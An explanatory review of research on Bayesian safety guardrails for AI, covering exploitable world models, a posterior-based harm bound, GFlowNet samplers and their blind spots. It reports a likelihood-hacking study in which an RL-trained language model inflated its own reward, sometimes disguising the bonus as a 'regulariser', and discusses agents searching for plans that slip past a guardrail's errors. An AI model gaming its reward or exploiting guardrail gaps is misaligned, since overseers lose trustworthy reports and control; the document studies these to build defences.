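The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that, in a world with finitely many states and actions, a model either ranks all policies exactly as the true rules for moving between states do or ranks at least one pair in the wrong order. A wrong model therefore can't rate some unequal policies as equal without also reversing the order of at least one pair. The only exceptions are cases in which the model or the true rules make every policy equally good.

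This holds whenever the available policies include every small adjustment of some policy. The proof uses the direction of adjustment that increases a policy's value fastest. If that direction differs anywhere between the model and the true rules, then, unless one of the two values is flat there, some small step raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. If the direction is the same everywhere, both give the same ranking of all policies. Restricting the agent to policies that are close to optimal, or almost free of randomness, does not help.

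The main text does not discuss guardrails, but the theorem can be applied to them by giving the agent a reward for every step without harm. An imperfect model will then rate some policy as safer than another that is actually less harmful. An agent that searches for plans its guardrail will accept could find such errors, even if the guardrail's model is accurate on average. The theorem does not show that these errors are large, and the paper acknowledges that small, rare ones are unlikely to matter for safety. A guardrail also compares an action with a fixed limit instead of ranking whole policies, so a ranking error does not by itself mean that a dangerous action gets through.

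The paper's other main result is more practical because it limits the size of the errors. Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true rules give to any set of next states. The model and the true rules cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, in opposite directions, if the agent's effective planning horizon is no longer than

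$$H(\varepsilon, d) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/d}}{2}$$

The effective horizon is roughly the number of future steps that count in the agent's plans. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a model with an error of 1% is safe in this sense for up to 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends this to 101 steps, so planning about ten times further ahead requires a model with a hundredth of the error. This suggests that a guardrail can estimate immediate harm with a much less accurate model than it needs to estimate harm that emerges after a long series of actions.

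### Judging safety by the posterior instead

The bounds in the harm paper are demanding because they concern the true risk. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which Bengio and colleagues released in July 2026, uses the posterior as its standard instead. Whitammer gave feedback on drafts but is not an author. Using the posterior removes the need to choose an $\alpha$ smaller than the true theory's prior. It also means relying on the posterior predictive, which performed about as well in the bandit game as the plausible set with an intermediate $\alpha$.

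The system has a predictor, trained to approximate the posterior, and a guardrail that decides whether to release each of the predictor's answers. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm both if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount.

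For example, a limit of 0.69 allows any increase that less than doubles the odds. That permits a rise from one in a million to almost two in a million, but also from 50% to almost 67%. The rule therefore limits how much the system can add relative to the existing risk, but not the total risk. It also treats silence as the safe option. The authors say that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

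Ten answers that each almost double the odds of harm could together raise them nearly a thousandfold, so the paper also sets a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, for the deployment as a whole. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering. This increase is calculated from the exact posterior, not from the predictor's own estimates.

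The main theorem limits the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

These quantities are defined on bands of predictors with similar loss, which measures how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that fraction in any band. If at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training can make them at most a thousand times more common there, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

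The proof takes a few lines. After training, the fraction of dangerous predictors in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the fraction across all bands cannot exceed that either. Showing that both factors are small is harder, and the paper argues for this without proving it.

The argument about $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would need many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. The paper presents this only as a rough guide, and its theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful here because one general flaw, such as a tendency to underestimate the harm of gradual manipulation, could produce all 10,000 errors. The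 paper's appendix acknowledges that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors have little effect on the loss.

The argument about $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training never rewards a predictor for what happens after the system releases its answers, so it does not directly favour dangerous predictors. This removes one important route to danger, but training could still favour them by accident, through some property they share with accurate predictors. According to the paper, neither $C_{\text{bad}}$ nor $R_{\text{shell}}$ can be computed directly in practice. Developers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, though finding none would not prove it.

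The safety case also depends on the exact posterior being safe when the guardrail uses it throughout a deployment. This is a separate assumption because a limit on each answer does not guarantee it.

The wider framework still requires realizability, meaning that at least one of the causal models the system considers must be correct, although the theorem's algebra does not use this assumption. The 2026 paper defends the assumption by allowing models of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, which together can express every known scientific theory. This makes it more plausible that a correct model is included. However, the proposed prior still favours short descriptions exponentially, so a long correct model can start with almost no weight. In the earlier paper, a tiny prior means that the guardrail must consult an enormous number of theories. It has no such effect under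 the 2026 standard, and a guardrail can meet that standard while allowing an action that the true theory would show to be dangerous. The 2026 paper treats it as a separate question whether there is enough data for the posterior to reveal such hazards, and its theorems do not settle that question.

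## How could neural networks supply the probabilities that the bound needs?

Exact posteriors are usually infeasible to compute because Bayes' rule divides by a sum over all theories. Each term is the product of a theory's prior and the probability of the data under that theory. A single term is often easy to calculate, but there are usually too many to add up. The exploding bandit has ten features, so its sum has 1,024 terms. With 100 features, the sum would have about $10^{30}$ terms, and a computer that handled a billion terms a second would need about 40 trillion years.

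An older way around this is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It starts from one theory, repeatedly proposes a small change, and accepts or rejects the change by comparing the products for the two theories, so it never needs the sum. Over a long enough run, it visits each theory in proportion to its posterior. But it is too slow for a guardrail that checks every action, because it can spend a very long time among similar theories before it reaches a different plausible group, and it has to start again when the data change.

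Amortized inference does most of the computation during training. A neural network takes the data as input and learns to sample theories with roughly their posterior probabilities. After training, drawing each sample takes little computation. A guardrail could draw 1,000 theories and average their probabilities of harm to estimate the posterior predictive. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* cites work on causal diagrams and language models as evidence that this approach is feasible.

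### Sampling in proportion to a reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a given reward. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 and applied it to designing molecules. The name comes from an analogy with water flowing through a network of pipes, where the amount that reaches each finished object should equal its reward.

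Earlier training methods checked the flow locally, one step or junction at a time, so information about the reward travelled slowly back through long sequences of steps. In *Trajectory balance*, Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022) gave a condition that covers a whole route, from the empty starting state $s_0$ to the finished object $s_n = x$:

$$Z \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(x) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)$$

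The forward probabilities $P_F$ are the network's chances of taking each step. The backward probabilities $P_B$ describe the route in reverse, giving the chance that each state came from the one before it. $R(x)$ is the reward, and $Z$ is the total reward of all possible objects, which the network learns as a single number. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the left side to the right. If the loss is zero on every route, the network samples objects exactly in proportion to their rewards.

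Suppose an object consists of two choices in a fixed order, each 0 or 1, and the rewards are 1 for 00, 1 for 01, 2 for 10 and 4 for 11. Then $Z = 8$. A fully trained network first chooses 1 with probability 6/8, because objects that begin with 1 have 6 of the 8 units of reward, and then chooses 1 again with probability 4/6. Each object has only one route, so the backward probabilities are all 1, and the condition for 11 is $8 \times 6/8 \times 4/6 = 4$. The network produces 11 half the time, 10 a quarter of the time, and 00 and 01 an eighth of the time each. A system trained to maximize reward would always produce 11.

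The backward probabilities matter when several routes lead to the same object. If the network could make the two choices in either order, two routes would lead to 11. Giving each route a backward probability of 1/2 makes its forward probability $4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} / 8 = 1/4$, and the two forward probabilities add up to the correct 1/2. Without this correction, objects with more routes would come up too often.

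To sample from a posterior over theories, one sets each theory's reward to its prior times the probability it gave the data. $Z$ is then the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule, so dividing a theory's reward by $Z$ gives its posterior probability. If the four objects above were theories, their posteriors would be 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Training doesn't require adding up the rewards of all theories, because each update uses only the rewards of the theories sampled for it.

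### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), with Whitammer as last author, applied this method to language models in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They treated a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, as a hidden variable linking the question to the answer. Given a question and its correct answer, some lines of reasoning are more probable than others. A language model can easily compute the probability of a complete text containing the question, reasoning and answer, but it cannot directly sample reasoning that fits a known answer, because it writes from left to right.

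The method trains a copy of the language model with a GFlowNet objective, using the original model's score as the reward. The trained copy can then write several lines of reasoning for a new question. Combining their answers is a form of averaging over theories, with each line of reasoning treated as a theory.

A toy task shows how GFlowNet training differs from maximizing reward. When asked for random whole numbers up to 100, a model strongly favoured some of them. Training with PPO, a common reward-maximizing method, made it give valid numbers but left the distribution skewed, since every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training made the distribution almost uniform, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

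The largest gains were in arithmetic, where the model had to add and subtract several numbers with a calculator that accepted only two at a time. Training used 50 worked solutions and 1,000 questions with answers, all with three or four numbers, so five-number problems tested whether the method generalized.

| Method | Accuracy, 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 20 examples | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
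| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO found text that scored highly under the original model but did not use the calculator correctly. The authors say this happened partly because the original model could not tell good reasoning from bad. Sampling in proportion to the score was more robust because it did not concentrate on a few such errors.

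Results on other tasks were more mixed. For classifying sentences from film reviews as fact or opinion, GFlowNet training reached 71.4% accuracy with ten labelled examples, compared with 64.3% for supervised fine-tuning. With 50 examples, supervised fine-tuning was slightly more accurate, at 89.7% compared with 87.7%. When filling in a missing sentence in a story, the GFlowNet produced sentences closer to the originals than prompting or supervised fine-tuning did.

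These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since the largest model had 6 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference from a language model's knowledge but does not correct that knowledge. This limitation applies to models of any size. If a model underestimates a danger, a perfect sampler will reproduce the underestimate.

### Better samplers, and the cost of approximation

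Much of Whitammer's later work is about samplers. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 study diffusion samplers, which turn random noise into a sample in many small steps, guided by a reward instead of example data. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2026) combines a learned sampler with an older Monte Carlo method, a pairing that the harm paper had suggested in general terms. Other papers cover sampling decision trees and mathematical formulas, which are closer to the theories that a guardrail would need. Whitammer also co-authored a 2025 paper on finding diverse weaknesses in language models so that developers can make them safer.

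A less encouraging result comes from *In-Context Parametric Inference* (2025), by Mittal, Bengio, Whitammer and colleagues. The paper compares two kinds of networks that read a dataset and fit a statistical model to it. One kind outputs the single best setting of the model's parameters (an amortized point estimate), and the other outputs a distribution over settings (an amortized posterior). They were tested on how well their outputs predicted new data, in tasks ranging from estimating an average to fitting small neural networks.

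Averaging over the exact posterior gives the best predictions in theory, but in the experiments the point estimates generally did better than the amortized posteriors, especially with many parameters. The posteriors remained competitive on some smaller problems.

The approximation seems to be at fault, because more accurate posteriors had much lower errors where they were available. In linear regression with 100 inputs, the exact posterior had an error of 14.5, compared with 22.9 to 32.7 for the amortized posteriors and 28.1 for the point estimates. In a nonlinear task with 25 inputs, running several MCMC chains gave an error of 80.2, compared with 95.7 for the best amortized posterior and 96.9 for the best point estimate. Some amortized posteriors had errors of nearly 300.

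A guardrail cannot solve this by switching to point estimates. In the earlier example, a guardrail that used only the single best explanation, theory A, would put the risk at 1%, even though theory C puts it at 90%. Accuracy on ordinary predictions is also little evidence that a network has kept improbable theories that predict serious harm.

### Programs that inflate their own scores

A sampler also needs a trustworthy reward. When theories are computer programs, the program itself may calculate the probability it gave to the data, and training can exploit this. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, first released in March 2026, studies this problem in probabilistic programs, which describe statistical models in code. Each program reports a score that should be the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data. The paper uses the term "likelihood hacking" for cases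 where the probabilities implied by these scores do not add up to 1 across all possible datasets.

Three coin tosses can produce eight possible datasets. A program that treats them as equally likely gives each a probability of 1/8 and reports a score of about −2.1. An extra line of code that adds 10 to the score would raise it to 7.9 for every dataset, but the supposed probabilities would then add up to about 22,000. A program whose probabilities add up to 1 cannot score above zero, because none of them can exceed 1.

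The authors trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, to write programs that explained three random yes-or-no values. They used reinforcement learning, with each program's own score as the reward. Two runs lasted 29 and 28 steps, with about 800 programs per step. Every five steps, they checked five to ten programs by adding up the probabilities each one assigned to the eight possible datasets.

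By step 5, one of the eight programs checked in each run was improper. Some later programs reached the maximum reward of 20, which corresponds to multiplying a probability by about 485 million. In a few, the added bonus had a name such as "regulariser", which made it look like standard statistical practice.

Only a small minority of programs contained exploits. Of roughly 17,000 working programs in each run, 64 in one run and 42 in the other had impossible scores above zero. The instructions listed the command for adding a bonus as available, so the model did not have to discover it. Even so, 4.6% and 3.6% of working programs used it, whereas fewer than 1% of programs from untrained models showed any kind of exploit.

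Such programs would undermine the harm bounds. The proof that the true theory's posterior probability rarely collapses relies on the posterior predictive probabilities of all possible observations adding up to at most 1. An improper theory can push that total above 1, so the true theory's posterior can collapse far more often than the theorem's bound. A GFlowNet would not fix this, because it would sample the improper theory in proportion to its inflated reward.

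The paper's remedy is a restricted programming language with three main rules. A program must score each data point exactly once, before using it for anything else. It cannot add arbitrary amounts to its score, and it cannot add probability distributions together without rescaling the total to 1. Every data point then contributes one proper probability, and the probabilities of all possible datasets provably add up to 1. The program with the highest expected score on new data is therefore the one closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

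The researchers also built checkers for two widely used languages, PyMC and Stan. The PyMC checker rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted the one honest program. The test was limited because the exploits came from the highest-scoring programs and mostly used the same trick. The checker cannot catch everything, because Python programs can alter themselves while running. Stan allows stricter checks, and about 62% of 1,163 existing Stan models would pass unchanged or with minor changes. A program that passes can still be badly wrong about harm, but it can no longer gain weight by misreporting how well it fits the data.

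### From GFlowNets to an "Explainer"

The February 2025 Scientist AI proposal suggested GFlowNets as a way to train a network to generate theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities. In the July 2026 paper on a disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues mention GFlowNets only in the title of a 2022 paper on causal diagrams, which they cite as an early implementation of training towards a posterior. They require a training objective that only the exact posterior minimizes, but do not commit to a particular one. Trajectory balance could meet that requirement in principle.

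In the 2026 design, a learned "Explainer" proposes hidden causes that may bear on a question, and the predictor then estimates how likely each one is. For example, if the data record that a company called its product safe, the Explainer must include "the product is safe" among the possible causes. It might also propose that the company had a reason to mislead its customers. The final answer is an average over several sets of proposed causes. Bengio and colleagues compare these proposals to chains of thought and cite the work on language models by Hu and colleagues.

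The Explainer only proposes causes, and the predictor evaluates them. This limits the damage from a bad proposal, but the Explainer could still omit an important cause, and the estimate of harm could then be too low.

The paper assumes that, with enough training, the predictor comes close to the posterior on almost all the questions it receives in use. Under this assumption, it proves that confident mistakes become rare, such as estimating the probability of harm at below 1% when the posterior puts it above 2%. Some rare questions may still produce such errors, so the paper recommends safety margins. If a predictor's error never exceeded two percentage points, a guardrail with a 10% limit could reject anything the predictor estimated at above 8%. Choosing the margin requires knowing how large the errors can be, including on questions raised by an agent that has learned which ones the predictor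 gets wrong.

### Theories that the sampler misses

A network can have almost no training loss on its own samples and still miss most of the posterior. In the example with two choices, suppose the network almost always chooses 0 first and has learned $Z = 2$. It produces 00 and 01 about half the time each, and the trajectory balance condition holds for both, because $2 \times 1/2 = 1$. But it almost never produces the other objects, which have three quarters of the total reward. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when the loss is zero on every route, including those the network hardly ever takes.

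Training can reduce the problem by making the network's choices more random and by reusing earlier samples. Hu and colleagues did both, but they describe exploration as an open problem, especially for more complex hidden variables.

Missing a theory can change a guardrail's estimate of harm out of proportion to the theory's posterior probability. If the sampler never produces C in the three-theory example, the posterior predictive falls only from 0.11 to 0.07, but the highest estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.20. A guardrail with a limit of 25% would allow the action, even though its risk of harm is 90% if C is true. The theorem's 95% guarantee does not cover this error, because the theorem assumes the guardrail has found every theory in the plausible set.

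Even a perfect sampler can miss theories by chance. C has a posterior of 0.05, so 20 samples would miss it about 36% of the time. In the exploding bandit, the 95% guarantee needs an $\alpha$ of about 0.00005. It would take about 60,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a theory with a posterior that small, far more than the 1,024 theories that exist. For the true theory with a 1,000-bit description, it would take more than $10^{302}$ samples.

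*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* suggests a more targeted search for the cautious theory, using sampling at a low temperature. This means raising each theory's score to a high power and sampling in proportion to the result. In the three-theory example, where the score is the posterior times the probability of harm, sampling in proportion to the score itself gives B, the cautious theory, about 54% of the time. Raising the scores to the tenth power increases this to about 95%, although the network must still have learned that B exists.

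The harm paper describes approximating the plausible set, whether by amortized inference or by Monte Carlo methods, as "much more difficult than approximating the posterior alone". The difficulty is that the guardrail needs every theory in the set, or at least the one that predicts the most harm. If a sampler misses a theory with a posterior probability of one in a million, the posterior predictive changes by about one in a million at most, but the highest estimate of harm can fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0.
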